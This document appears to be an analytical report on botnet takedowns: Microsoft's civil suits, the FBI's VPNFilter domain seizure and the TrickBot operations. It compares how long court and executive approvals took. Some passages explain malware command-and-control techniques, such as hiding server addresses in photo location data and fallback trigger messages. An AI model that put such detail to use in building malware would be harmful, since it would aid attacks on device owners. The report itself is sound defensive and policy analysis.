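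The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was glad to see the botnet gone but thought the method too risky. Its representative said that if nothing went wrong, it would be because of luck and the "surprising politeness" of the malware's authors. The worry was reasonable, because the FBI was sending commands to software written by criminals, on machines that might be in use for important work, without consulting their owners. Others feared that the FBI would later use the precedent for purposes unrelated to malware. But an informal survey of the security community found support for cleaning computers without the owners' consent.

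Coreflood was also an easier target than most. Its malware changed domains only twice a month, and investigators had worked out the names in advance. Some of the companies that controlled the names were in Singapore, Britain and Australia, outside the court's jurisdiction, but they cooperated voluntarily.

### Necurs, 2020

On 10 March 2020, Microsoft announced the takedown of Necurs, a botnet that had infected more than nine million computers. Microsoft's *New action to disrupt world’s largest online criminal network* calls the operation "the result of eight years of tracking and planning", counting from 2012, when Microsoft and others first observed the botnet. Eight years is a long preparation time by the definition used here, but it doesn't measure how long a lawsuit takes to prepare. Microsoft took legal action against many other botnets during those years, so it could presumably have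 sued over Necurs earlier had it been ready or made the case a priority. Microsoft doesn't say when the planning began.

The federal court in Brooklyn issued its order on 5 March, five days before the announcement. As described in Law Street Media's *Microsoft Sues Malware Operators for Trademark Infringement*, the complaint relied on the same hacking, communications and trademark laws as the Waledac case ten years earlier. Dealing with the botnet's future domains was a larger task than obtaining the order. Necurs used a domain generation algorithm, and Microsoft had predicted more than six million names it would produce over the next 25 months, about 240,000 a month. The order covered only infrastructure in the United States, so Microsoft reported the names to registries around the world and worked with partners in 35 countries.

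The court granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March, 26 days after the first order. It made the injunction permanent by default on 20 September 2021, more than 18 months after the takedown (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, 2021). The list of predicted names would have run out around April 2022, and defenders would then have needed a new one.

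Default judgments are slow in other cases too. In its 2013 suit against Bamital, a botnet that faked clicks on advertisements, Microsoft asked for a default judgment on 24 October 2013. The judge granted it 160 days later, on 2 April 2014 (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18*, 2014), but stopping the botnet did not depend on that judgment.

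### Lumma Stealer and the cases since

Lumma Stealer is malware that its developer rents to other criminals, who use it to steal passwords, bank details and cryptocurrency. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows computers between 16 March and 16 May 2025. It filed a sealed complaint in a federal court in Georgia on 13 May, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft leads crackdown on Lumma Stealer malware with DOJ, Europol and others*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How a global malware operation was taken down from a federal court* (2025) reports that the restraining order named ten unidentified defendants, including a developer in Russia known as "Shamel".

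Microsoft announced the action on 21 May, so decision and execution together took at most eight days. In that time Microsoft and its partners seized, suspended or blocked about 2,300 domains. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* adds that the Justice Department seized the malware's central command structure at the same time, while Europol's European Cybercrime Center and Japan's Cybercrime Control Center helped suspend infrastructure in their own regions. Coordinating these actions may have taken some of the eight days, since a seizure in one country would have warned the operators in the others.

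More recent cases follow the same pattern. In September 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that a New York court had let it seize 338 websites belonging to RaccoonO365, a service that sold ready-made kits for stealing Microsoft passwords. In January 2026 it used American and British court orders against RedVDS, which rented virtual computers to fraudsters. Digital Watch's *Microsoft obtains UK and US court orders to disable cybercrime infrastructure* describes this as the company's first major civil cybercrime case outside the United States. In May 2026 Microsoft obtained a restraining order against four John Does behind Fox Tempest. According to internetcases' *Computer Crime*, Fox Tempest had fraudulently obtained certificates that made malware look like trusted software.

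The case against Amadey and StealC, two malware families that shared infrastructure, has the most complete public record. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) lists the court papers by date. Microsoft filed its complaint in Miami on 10 June 2026, along with requests to seal the case, serve the defendants electronically and obtain evidence quickly. Several of the requests had a draft order attached for the judge to sign. The judge granted these requests and the restraining order on 11 June. On 23 June Microsoft asked the court to unseal the case and change the order, and the next day it published its notice to the defendants. The court issued the modified order on 25 June, 14 days after the first, and the preliminary injunction on 7 July.

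Microsoft says its investigators used AI tools to find the connections between the two families in minutes instead of hours or days. Even if this is accurate, the tools shortened one step of the investigation, and Microsoft doesn't say how long the whole investigation took.

| Case | Complaint filed | First order | Action | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac | 22 February 2010 | 22 February 2010 | Domains offline within 48 hours | Less than a day |
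| Rustock | 9 February 2011 | 9 March 2011 | Announced 17 March | 28 days |
| Coreflood | 11 April 2011 | 12 April 2011 | Announced 13 April | 1 day |
| Necurs | Date unknown | 5 March 2020 | Announced 10 March | Unknown |
| Pandemic phishing | 30 June 2020 | 1 July 2020 | Date unknown | 1 day |
| Lumma Stealer | 13 May 2025 | By 21 May 2025 | Announced 21 May | At most 8 days |
| Amadey and StealC | 10 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | Notice published 24 June | 1 day |

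The phishing case in the table didn't involve a botnet, but it gives one of the better comparisons of preparation time and decision time. Criminals were sending emails about a "COVID-19 bonus" that tricked people into giving a malicious application access to their Microsoft accounts. Microsoft first identified the campaign in December 2019. Law360's *Microsoft Sues To Block 'COVID-19 Themed' Phishing Scheme* dates the complaint to 30 June 2020 and the restraining order to the next day. Preparation took six to seven months and the decision took one day. However, Microsoft spent part of those months blocking the criminals by technical means, and sued only when they came back with a new theme.

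The announcement dates are less exact than the court dates. A company may finish seizing domains days before it tells the public, so the execution times in the table are mostly upper limits.

### When the operators return

Steven Masada of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit said at the time that the company expected Lumma's operators to rebuild. He hoped the court would appoint a monitor who could quickly authorize the seizure of new domains, so that Microsoft wouldn't have to go back to the judge each time the operators registered a replacement. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes monitors in several cases against state-backed hackers. One oversaw the case against the Chinese group Nickel from December 2021 until June 2025, and another served until March 2025 in a case against the Russian group Strontium that began in 2016.

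Microsoft's summary does not say when Lumma returned, so the duration of the effect is unknown. In 2026 the company still called its disruption of Lumma "ongoing" and had added the malware to an automated programme meant to prevent the operators from rebuilding. This suggests that the seizures of May 2025 were not enough on their own. The same happened with Kelihos, a spam botnet that Microsoft disrupted in September 2011. By early February 2012 the company was reporting on new malware related to it.

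Microsoft used this method against TrickBot in October 2020, and other companies have adopted it. In May 2025 Google obtained a restraining order against the operators of BadBox 2.0, which *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (S.D.N.Y. 2025) describes as a botnet of more than ten million devices.

### No-IP and the case against one-sided orders

Some critics object that these lawsuits let private companies police the internet with orders that nobody opposes. Their strongest evidence is the No-IP case of 2014. No-IP provides dynamic DNS, which gives a computer a fixed name even when its internet address changes. Customers use it for ordinary purposes such as reaching a computer at home, but criminals had used it to control two malware families, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, which Microsoft had detected more than 7.4 million times in a year. A federal court gave Microsoft authority over 23 domains before No-IP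 could respond, and Microsoft announced the action on 30 June.

Microsoft planned to send malicious traffic to a sinkhole and let the rest through, but many of No-IP's legitimate customers lost service. No-IP complained that Microsoft had not contacted it about the abuse before going to court. Microsoft blamed the outage on a technical error and accepted in the settlement that No-IP had not knowingly taken part in the crimes. Microsoft's summary of the case mentions the 23 domains and the redirected traffic but omits the outage.

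Microsoft had done something similar two years earlier with fewer reported problems. To stop the Nitol botnet, it took control of 3322.org, a Chinese domain with about 70,000 malicious subdomains. In 16 days, Microsoft blocked more than 609 million connections and let through almost 35 million valid requests. It then returned the domain to its owner, who agreed to block the malicious subdomains. That result may have made the No-IP plan look safer than it was.

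Even the Waledac order, which Microsoft prepared carefully, affected an innocent owner. Microsoft had told the court that the 277 domains had no legitimate purpose, but Stephen Paluck, who owned one of them, debtbgonesite.com, said he had no idea it was part of a botnet. Microsoft bought the domain from him and helped him clean his computer. He got a remedy because he came forward, and because Microsoft could afford to settle quickly and wanted to.

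Security specialists complained about the Zeus case of 2012. When Microsoft took over the botnets' domains, it also took some that researchers were using to study Zeus. A Dutch security firm said that Microsoft had used information from a private mailing list without permission and had interfered with criminal investigations. Microsoft's lawyer replied that disruption usefully supplements prosecutions, which are hard to bring, and that an order without notice requires secrecy, so the company had to tell as few people as possible. That secrecy also keeps a judge from hearing about conflicts with research and criminal investigations before granting the order.

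Courts impose limits. The Zeus order required Microsoft to interfere as little as possible with the companies carrying it out and to pay them for their work, and it barred Microsoft from reading the contents of redirected traffic. In the later injunction, the court asked foreign registries to help but did not order them to. But a judge who decides within a day relies heavily on the plaintiff's account of the facts, and if the case ends in a default judgment, an opponent may never challenge that account. Microsoft can also have a commercial interest in the outcome. For example, Bamital's false clicks were costing its advertising business millions of dollars.

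The objection is strongest when criminals share a domain with legitimate users. A judge could require the plaintiff to show that it can keep legitimate traffic running, or to give an apparently honest provider confidential notice before the order takes effect. This would probably add days and could lead to a leak, but the delay seems worth it for a service like No-IP. The case for waiting is much weaker when only the malware uses the domain.

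## VPNFilter, 2018: a domain seized the day after the affidavit

The FBI seized only one domain name to disrupt VPNFilter, a botnet of home routers and storage devices, whereas Microsoft's civil suits often covered hundreds or thousands. Cisco Talos (2018), Cisco's security research group, estimated that VPNFilter had infected at least 500,000 devices in at least 54 countries. Its operators could use the devices to steal passwords, disguise the origin of other attacks and monitor Modbus, a protocol for controlling industrial equipment. They could also destroy the devices with a command that overwrote part of their built-in software and restarted them. Few owners would have been able to repair the damage.

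### From one router to an affidavit

McKeown begins his account on 21 August 2017, when FBI agents in Pittsburgh interviewed a woman whose home router was infected. She confirmed that she had not let anyone install malware on it, gave the agents the router and allowed them to put a tap on her home network. The tap showed the router trying to reach a Photobucket account named "nikkireed11". Because she consented, the agents did not need a warrant to take the router or tap the network.

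On about 9 March 2018 the FBI met an expert who had been analysing router malware from VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. One sample contained four Photobucket accounts and another contained twelve. Both included the account "nikkireed11" and the domain toknowall.com. A second expert, who met the FBI on a date McKeown does not give, examined the same samples and found that the malware used the domain only if Photobucket failed.

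The tap alone would probably not have revealed the domain, because routers contacted it only when they couldn't reach Photobucket. McKeown reports only the Photobucket connection from the woman's router. The FBI therefore seems to have learned about the domain from the expert, 200 days after the interview. McKeown doesn't say what investigators did in between.

| Date | Event | Days from the affidavit |
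|---|---|---|
| 21 August 2017 | FBI agents interview the router's owner | 274 before |
| About 9 March 2018 | The first expert describes the malware to the FBI | 74 before |
| 8 May | Infections rise sharply in Ukraine | 14 before |
| 17 May | Infections rise there again | 5 before |
| 22 May | McKeown swears the affidavit and the judge signs the warrant | Same day |
| 23 May | The FBI takes control of the domain | 1 after |

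The preparation time was at least 274 days. It may have been longer, because McKeown doesn't say when the FBI learned of numerous possible victims across the United States. But CyberScoop's *FBI shuts down domain behind Russian ‘VPNFilter’ botnet* reports that the woman handed over her router because she suspected malware, so she may have alerted the FBI. Either way, the operators had a long head start. In a retrospective a year after the takedown, Cisco Talos dated the registration of toknowall.com to December 2015, about 20 months before the interview.

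### Why one domain mattered

VPNFilter infected a device in stages. The first stage survived a reboot, and its main task was to find a server and download the second stage, which could steal files, run commands and destroy the device. A reboot removed the second stage, so the operators needed a reliable way to tell the first stage where to find the server.

They hid the server's address in the location data of a photograph. Securelist's *VPNFilter EXIF to C2 mechanism analysed*, from the security company Kaspersky, works through a picture that was on toknowall.com. Its latitude consisted of the numbers 97, 30 and −175, and its longitude of −118, 140 and −22. No real place has a latitude above 90, but the malware was using the numbers only for arithmetic. It added 90 to the first latitude number, which gave 187, and 180 to the first longitude number, which gave 62. It then calculated the four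 parts of the address:

- 187 + 30 = 217
- 187 − 175 = 12
- 62 + 140 = 202
- 62 − 22 = 40

The result was 217.12.202.40, a known VPNFilter server. If the operators lost that server, they could upload a new picture with a different address.

Defenders had to remove the pictures on Photobucket and seize the operators' domain together, because infected devices used the pictures to find a server and turned to the domain if the pictures were gone. According to Shadowserver's *VPNFilter* (2018), the authorities compelled Photobucket to remove the accounts at the same time as they seized the domain. The malware had no domain generation algorithm to supply further names, so devices that looked for a server after that reached the FBI.

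But the malware had a third method, which McKeown does not mention. If both Photobucket and the domain failed, the first stage waited for a message containing a particular sequence of four bytes followed by the address of a new server. An operator could send this message directly to the device, so no order to a registry or a website could block it.

### What the court authorized

Magistrate Judge Lisa Pupo Lenihan of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania signed the *Warrant of Seizure and Sealing Order* on 22 May, the day McKeown swore his affidavit. The warrant ordered VeriSign to lock and redirect toknowall.com and gave agents 14 days to serve it in person or by fax or email. Courthouse News reports that the FBI executed it the next day, Wednesday, 23 May.

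The decision therefore took less than a day, and carrying it out took about one day. CyberScoop reports that the order was issued on Wednesday, but the judge dated it Tuesday.

The court sealed the papers because disclosure could lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously endanger the investigation. Yet the Justice Department announced the seizure the next day and made the order public. Secrecy mattered most until VeriSign changed the domain's settings, because after that the operators could find out that they had lost it.

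McKeown told the court that the FBI's server would record where each connection came from, including the device's IP address, but none of its contents, such as stolen data. In its *Application*, the Justice Department also requested a pen-register and trap-and-trace order, which allows investigators to record who communicates with whom. The order would cover the addressing and routing information of communications to and from the government's servers. Such an order requires less evidence than a seizure. In its *Order*, the court relied on a government lawyer's certification that the information investigators were likely to obtain was relevant to an ongoing investigation.

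McKeown proposed that the FBI only collect the routers' addresses, which Shadowserver would pass to internet providers and national computer emergency response teams so that they could help the owners. The FBI would send nothing back to the routers, whereas in the Coreflood case seven years earlier it had answered infected computers with a command that stopped the malware.

### What set the date

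By May 2018, Cisco Talos had been studying VPNFilter for several months with law enforcement and other partners. On 8 May it saw a sharp rise in infections, almost all of them in Ukraine, where most infected devices used a separate control server. Its researchers had also found that the malware contained the same encryption error as BlackEnergy, which attackers had used against Ukraine's electricity companies in 2015. They immediately began preparing to publish their unfinished research. A second rise on 17 May strengthened their decision.

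Ukraine's security service thought an attack might disrupt the Champions League football final in Kyiv on 26 May. In its retrospective, Cisco Talos suggested other possible dates for an attack, including the Orthodox holiday on 28 May, Ukraine's Constitution Day in late June, and the anniversary of NotPetya, destructive malware that had struck the country in June 2017. No attack followed, so nobody can say whether the operators had chosen any of these dates. An agency that wanted to disrupt the botnet before the football final had 18 days from the first rise in infections.

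The plan to publish probably gave the FBI a deadline too. The Talos post listed toknowall.com and all twelve Photobucket accounts. If it had appeared while the operators still controlled those channels, they could have used them to move devices to new servers before the FBI acted. Dark Reading's *Talos* reports that, according to Craig Williams of Talos, US and international law enforcement agreed with the decision to go public. Talos then published the post on the same day the FBI seized the domain.

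There is little sign that this urgency made the court faster. McKeown did not mention the May infections or a coming attack, and he referred to Ukraine only when describing BlackEnergy's history. He argued that there was probable cause, as he would have had to in any seizure case. He asked to serve the warrant at any hour, but the reason he gave was VeriSign's convenience. The courts in the Coreflood and Amadey cases also granted their first orders within a day of the complaint, without a comparable threat. Prosecutors may have warned the judge informally that an urgent application was coming, which these papers would not show. Even if they did, a routine application might have taken just a few days longer, which is little compared with the 274 days that came before it.

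Urgency more likely determined when the FBI applied. The last investigative step that McKeown dates is the expert meeting of about 9 March. He swore his affidavit 74 days later, two weeks after infections first rose. The FBI may have spent some of that time on the second expert's analysis, approvals within the Justice Department, and arrangements with Photobucket and Shadowserver. It may also have chosen to keep watching the operators, who would learn from a seizure that the FBI had found them. When the Justice Department announced the operation, John Demers, who led its National Security Division, said the department was committed to "disrupting, not just watching" such threats. His statement doesn't prove that the FBI had been waiting, but if it had, a faster legal procedure would not have brought the seizure forward.

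Identifying the operators may also have taken time, although the statute did not require it. McKeown attributed VPNFilter to the Russian group Sofacy and listed "sandworm" as another name for it. Securelist objected that most security companies had treated Sofacy and Sandworm as separate groups, and that the encryption error alone supported only a low-confidence link to BlackEnergy.

### What the seizure left on the devices

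The seizure left the routers infected and did not by itself disconnect a second stage that was already running. Cisco Talos's technical analysis shows that the second stage had its own list of control servers and did not need toknowall.com to reach them. Cisco Talos later claimed that seizing the infrastructure stopped the operators from sending orders to infected devices, but that is too strong if it refers to the domain alone. Some of the other servers may also have gone offline, since Securelist found that 217.12.202.40 appeared to be down.

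The authorities therefore asked the public to help. The FBI's *Foreign Cyber Actors Target Home and Office Routers and Networked Devices Worldwide* (2018), a notice to industry dated 23 May, recommended that anyone with a home or small-office router reboot it. Two days later US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, gave the same advice. A reboot erased the second stage and made the first stage look for instructions again. Because Photobucket was unavailable, the first stage would then contact the FBI's server, which would record the device's address.

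However, rebooting did not remove the first stage. Cisco Talos advised owners to restore the factory settings and install the latest software, and asked internet providers to reboot the routers they supplied. Many owners could not easily follow the full advice. The security company Trend Micro points out that people who get a router from their provider often cannot log in to update it.

A rebooted router could also be left waiting for a special message from the operators. Williams told journalists that operators who had a router's IP address could retake it "in a few minutes". They probably had many of these addresses, because the malware's second stage reported them to its control server, although home IP addresses can change. But the operators would have had to contact the routers directly, which Shadowserver noted would make the operators easier to detect.

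Far fewer devices contacted the FBI's server than Talos had estimated were infected. At first Shadowserver counted about 14,000 IP addresses a day, roughly half of them in Ukraine. Shadowserver (2022) later put the peak at 14,966, on 24 July 2018, about 3% of Talos's estimate of 500,000. A daily count and an estimate of all infections are not directly comparable. Some owners had presumably never rebooted, others may already have cleaned their devices, and some internet services blocked the domain. Still, the gap suggests that many victims never appeared on the list Shadowserver sent.

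The FBI would have needed a remote-access warrant, like the one it obtained for the Exchange servers in 2021, to change anything on the routers. Such a warrant would have helped only with devices in the United States, whereas the domain seizure affected devices everywhere.

The FBI's server also left a gap that took more than two years to address. It did not give the malware a valid picture, so the first stage treated the domain as a failure and began waiting for the special message. By January 2021, Trend Micro had made a picture that encoded the address of Shadowserver's server, so that the malware would keep contacting the defenders instead of waiting for an attacker. While Shadowserver was deploying it, the two organizations sent the special message to 5,447 devices that still contacted the server on a single day. Of these, 363 connected back, which meant that anyone who understood the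 malware could have taken them over.

The operators do not seem to have used the opportunity. Security Affairs quotes a later 2018 Talos report that found no sign of them trying to reconnect. Williams believed that publicly naming the group had deterred it. It may also have preferred to build something new. In February 2022, British and American agencies announced that Sandworm was using Cyclops Blink, more advanced router malware that Shadowserver describes as a replacement for VPNFilter. Cyclops Blink had been active since at least June 2019, about 13 months after the seizure, and the agencies took another 32 months to expose it.

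## TrickBot, 2020: a military operation and a court order against one botnet

The FBI needed a judge's approval to seize VPNFilter's domain. In autumn 2020 the US military disrupted another botnet, TrickBot, without going to a court, and within weeks Microsoft used a civil restraining order against the same botnet.

TrickBot began in 2016 as malware that stole banking passwords. Its operators later let ransomware gangs in through the infected machines, and by 2020 Microsoft said more than a million devices were infected. American officials and Microsoft feared that ransomware would lock computers that states needed for the presidential election on 3 November.

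Cyber Command, the part of the US armed forces that operates in computer networks, carried out the military operation. It gets permission from within the executive branch, under mostly secret rules.

### Presidential Policy Directive 20

In October 2012, President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which set out principles for using cyberspace against adversaries in peacetime as well as in war. The directive was top secret but leaked in June 2013, so outsiders know its text better than that of the policy that replaced it.

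A proposed operation went through a review led by the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and security policy. The Day's *Trump gives the military more latitude to use offensive cyber tools* says that the State Department and the intelligence agencies were among those who vetted it, and that the president made the final decision. The directive required his approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious property damage, retaliation against the United States or serious harm to its foreign relations. He also had to approve operations likely to have effects inside the United States, except in an emergency, according to Common Dreams (2013). Washington Free Beacon's *Cyber War Details Revealed* says that the defence secretary could authorize such "Emergency Cyber Actions" without asking the president first.

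For a botnet, each agency would have had its own concerns. The State Department would have asked which countries the control servers were in and whether to tell their governments. An intelligence agency might already have been watching one of those servers and would have wanted it left alone. The FBI might have been building a criminal case. Any of them could object, and the objection then had to go to more senior officials. The process was this cautious because, as the directive warned, the internet is global and even a subtle or secret operation could affect places its planners did not intend.

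People who had to use the process complained about it. Aaron Hughes, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, told reporters that "there was always pushback". According to C4ISRNET's *It's a new era for cyber operations, but questions remain* (2018), Senator Mike Rounds said at a September 2018 hearing that the directive had "virtually paralyzed" Cyber Command's offensive operations outside armed conflict. Neither gave a figure in days or weeks.

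### Operation Glowing Symphony

The best-documented operation under PPD-20 is Glowing Symphony, which Cyber Command launched in late 2016 to destroy the networks that Islamic State used to spread propaganda. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, obtained six Cyber Command documents about it and published them in January 2020. In its announcement, reprinted in History News Network's *National Security Archive Releases USCYBERCOM documents* (2020), the Archive stressed that the operation was complex and hard to coordinate. Part of the coordination was deconfliction, or checking that one agency's operation won't spoil another's.

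The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal* reports that an intervention by the National Security Council delayed the operation, and that Cyber Command had trouble getting timely authority to attack its targets. Heavy redactions make the delay hard to measure. Press accounts from 2017, which relied on unnamed officials, describe several weeks of argument before the launch.

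By those accounts, the argument was about servers in third countries. Islamic State rented space from ordinary hosting companies, some of them in countries friendly to the United States. The Pentagon thought it could delete the group's material without telling those governments, since it meant to touch nothing else on the servers. The State Department, the CIA and the FBI wanted to tell them first, because an ally that found out afterwards might share less intelligence or stop helping with investigations. The White House eventually had several governments notified, and the operation went ahead.

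Cyber Command's approval took several weeks, while most of the court decisions in earlier cases took about a day. The several weeks include talks with foreign partners, which Cyber Command held after it had asked for permission. Microsoft and the FBI held theirs before they went to a judge, so the court times don't include them.

The wait also did not ruin the operation. Cyber Command's own assessments, written 30 and 120 days after the launch, judged that it had "successfully contested" Islamic State online, according to The Washington Times (2020). CyberScoop reports that the same documents also show that operators struggled to vet targets and collect data, and that the other side came close to discovering them at least once. An outside review is supposed to catch poorly vetted targets, among other problems.

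### Delegation under National Security Presidential Memorandum 13

President Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). John Bolton, his national security adviser, had pushed for the change and later wrote in his memoir that the approval process had been "frozen solid" when he arrived.

The text of NSPM-13 is still secret, so every public account of it depends on officials' descriptions. The fullest on-the-record description is a sentence by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress receives long awaited memorandum from White House on cyber policy*. He said the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations in cyberspace. C4ISRNET adds that the delegation is for particular missions. The president therefore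 decides once on a type of mission against a type of target, and the defence secretary can approve operations within it.

The limit of the delegation is less certain. PJ Media's *White House Authorizes “Offensive Operations” As Part of New Cyber Security Strategy* (2018) reproduces a Washington Post passage in which unnamed people familiar with the policy said the military could act without lengthy approval as long as the action stayed below a "use of force" and below the level of death, destruction or significant economic impact. If they were right, the president still decides on the most serious operations, much as he did under PPD-20, and the main change is to operations below that level.

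Congress made military cyber operations easier to authorize in the defence authorization act for 2019, which became law in the same month. One section declares that secret military operations in cyberspace count as "traditional military activity". US law exempts such activity from the requirement that the president sign a written finding before any covert action and report it to the intelligence committees, so Pentagon lawyers no longer had to argue for the exemption case by case. Another section lets the president and the defence secretary authorize Cyber Command to disrupt systematic attacks in cyberspace by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, including attempts to influence American elections, but it does not mention criminal gangs.

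Congress waited more than 17 months to see NSPM-13. After reading it, Representative Jim Langevin said he was more confident that it contained the necessary checks. His opinion carries some weight because he had pressed the White House for the document and had no obvious reason to defend it.

The State Department kept trying to regain influence. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reported in November 2022 that a revised memorandum had gone to President Biden for review and that the Pentagon had kept most of its powers. An official said the revision would require the Pentagon to send the White House details of its plans well before an operation and would let other agencies register objections through a documented procedure. This would have restored part of the old review but given other agencies less power to block operations than they had before.

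Later officials still treated NSPM-13 as the governing document. Katie Sutton, whom Trump nominated in 2025 as assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, promised to re-evaluate it (The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails*). In December 2025, four unnamed people told Nextgov/FCW that the White House planned to re-examine it as part of a new cyber strategy, but warned that the plans could change (*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*). The White House does not appear to have announced a finished revision since.

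| | PPD-20 (2012) | NSPM-13 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves an ordinary operation | The president, after review by the agencies | The defence secretary, within missions the president has delegated |
| Who can slow it down | The State Department, intelligence agencies and others | Fewer agencies; the 2022 revision would let them register objections |
| What still goes to the president | Significant consequences; effects inside the United States, except in an emergency | Reportedly, use of force, death, destruction or significant economic impact |
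| How outsiders know | Leaked text | Officials' descriptions |

### What Cyber Command did to TrickBot

No published order shows when anyone proposed the TrickBot operation or who approved it. Public knowledge of it comes from press reports based on unnamed officials and from security researchers who were watching the botnet. These sources date the operation to late September 2020, with a second round at the start of October.

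Machines infected with TrickBot regularly downloaded a configuration file that listed the addresses of their control servers. The researchers saw infected machines receive a false file that gave the server's address as 127.0.0.1. Every computer uses that address to reach itself, so a machine that accepted the file would contact itself instead of a control server and receive no instructions. Someone also added millions of fake victim records to the operators' database, which made the real ones harder to find.

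The FBI sent similar commands to Coreflood in 2011, but under a court order that limited them to computers in the United States. Cyber Command had no court order. TrickBot had many American victims, and a false file sent to the whole botnet would have reached their machines. Under PPD-20, an operation with effects inside the United States would normally have needed the president's approval. NSPM-13's requirements for such an operation are not public.

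Officials told reporters at the time that they did not expect the operation to destroy TrickBot for good. They wanted to keep its operators busy until the election. The false file took no servers away from the operators and left the malware on the victims' machines. A machine cut off from its servers could still look for a new one through a back-up channel. A second round followed soon after, which suggests that the operators had largely recovered from the first. There are no public figures for the share of machines that accepted the false file or how long they stayed cut off.

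### What Microsoft did to TrickBot

Microsoft sued in federal court in Virginia in early October and announced the court's order on 12 October, so the decision and the start of the action together took about a week. An association of financial companies joined the suit because TrickBot's operators were stealing from their customers. Microsoft added a new argument to its usual ones, that the malware's authors had infringed its copyright by copying its code. The order let Microsoft and its partners get the servers' addresses disabled, make the data on the servers inaccessible, and stop the operators from renting more servers.

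Microsoft published its results up to 18 October:

| TrickBot servers | Identified | Disabled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use when the action began | 69 | 62 | 90% |
| Added by the operators afterwards | 59 | 58 | 98% |
| Total | 128 | 120 | 94% |

The operators tried to add 59 servers in about six days to replace the 62 they had lost. Microsoft did well because it kept disabling servers after the first round. If it had stopped there, the botnet would have had 66 working servers, almost as many as before. Most of the original servers that survived were hijacked household devices such as routers, which no hosting company could switch off.

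The 94% is Microsoft's own count, and it covers only the servers Microsoft knew about. It also overstates the damage, since an infected machine needs to reach only one working server to get a new list of servers. On 28 October, 16 days after Microsoft's announcement, US agencies warned hospitals of an imminent wave of ransomware and named TrickBot as one of the tools behind it. New TrickBot campaigns followed in 2021, and the operators did not shut the botnet down until early 2022. The election passed without the attack officials had feared, but it is not known whether the operators had planned one.

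### Two actions without coordination

Press reports described the two efforts as separate. Microsoft was apparently already working on its own case when it learned that the government had begun acting against TrickBot. No sign of joint planning has emerged since.

The overlap may have helped, because operators who had just repaired their configuration files then had to replace their servers. It could also have hurt Microsoft's operation. Microsoft had spent months mapping the control servers and needed that map to be accurate on the day of the order. Cyber Command's attack two weeks earlier gave the operators a reason to move the servers, and it might also have changed the traffic that Microsoft's researchers were studying. Security researchers had complained about Microsoft for a similar reason in 2012, when its Zeus takedown disrupted their work.

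The old interagency review might not have prevented this. It brought together government agencies, while Microsoft was a private company preparing a sealed lawsuit and had good reason to tell few people. Unless the FBI or another agency knew about the suit and mentioned it, the review could have taken weeks and still missed the only other party about to act.

### Delegation or review

Supporters of delegation argue that slow approval causes missed opportunities. Kate Charlet, a former senior Pentagon cyber official, said the military should be able to act quickly if it has a chance to stop, for example, a Russian operation against American infrastructure. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that joint operations with other countries had suffered because the State Department took so long to agree. In May 2022, as Biden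 considered changing NSPM-13, Representative Mike Gallagher urged him to leave it as it was because it gave the Pentagon "speed and agility" (WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022)).

They can also point to results such as Cyber Command's 2018 operation, which used its new powers to cut off internet access at a Russian "troll farm" that had spread disinformation around the 2016 election. Cyber Command later acted against Russian operations in Ukraine. A White House official said in 2019 that the new procedure was much quicker and had brought "operational success" (WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*).

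Delegation is very likely faster, because it removes steps that took time, but how much faster is unknown. Most of the people who praise its speed work or speak for the institutions that gained the power, and none of them has published the time from proposal to approval for any operation under either policy.

CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* describes the old review as an intricate legal and policy process that its defenders valued as a way to think through an attack's possible repercussions. State Department officials and others complained that NSPM-13 put military aims first and gave too little weight to diplomacy, human rights and the private companies whose equipment an operation passes through. The original memorandum largely prevented the State Department from telling foreign countries that Cyber Command was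 using infrastructure on their territory.

Glowing Symphony supports them on one point. Cyber Command is badly placed to decide alone whether to warn an ally, because the State Department and the CIA would face most of the consequences if the ally took offence. But officials could settle in advance which governments want notice and how much, and the review of a particular operation could then take hours. TrickBot shows a limit to the case for faster approval. The operation was approved faster, but the botnet's operators seem to have repaired the disruption within days, so for a botnet the ability to repeat an action matters at least as much as how soon the first one starts. Delegation makes repeating an action easier, since the defence secretary does not have to go back to the president for the second round.

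### Company hackers under government approval

Since August 2026 the US government has been building a procedure that would combine the two approaches used against TrickBot. The White House memorandum of 12 August, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), orders a programme in which vetted American companies may break into, disrupt or destroy foreign criminal groups' systems on the government's behalf. TrickBot's operators would have been an obvious target.

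Two directors run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. When a company proposes an operation, the directors consult each other, and one must approve it in writing before the company acts. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) notes the similarity to NSPM-13 and stresses that companies get no right to "hack back" on their own initiative.

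This procedure restores much of the old interagency review. The directors must have each operation checked against the plans of the State Department, the Treasury, the military, the intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement. Before the directors approve anything aimed at an American, the Justice Department must make sure it has whatever authorization it needs, from a judge if necessary. An operation against a botnet with many American victims could therefore need a warrant as well as the directors' approval. A company that finds it has hit a computer in the United States by mistake must stop and report it immediately.

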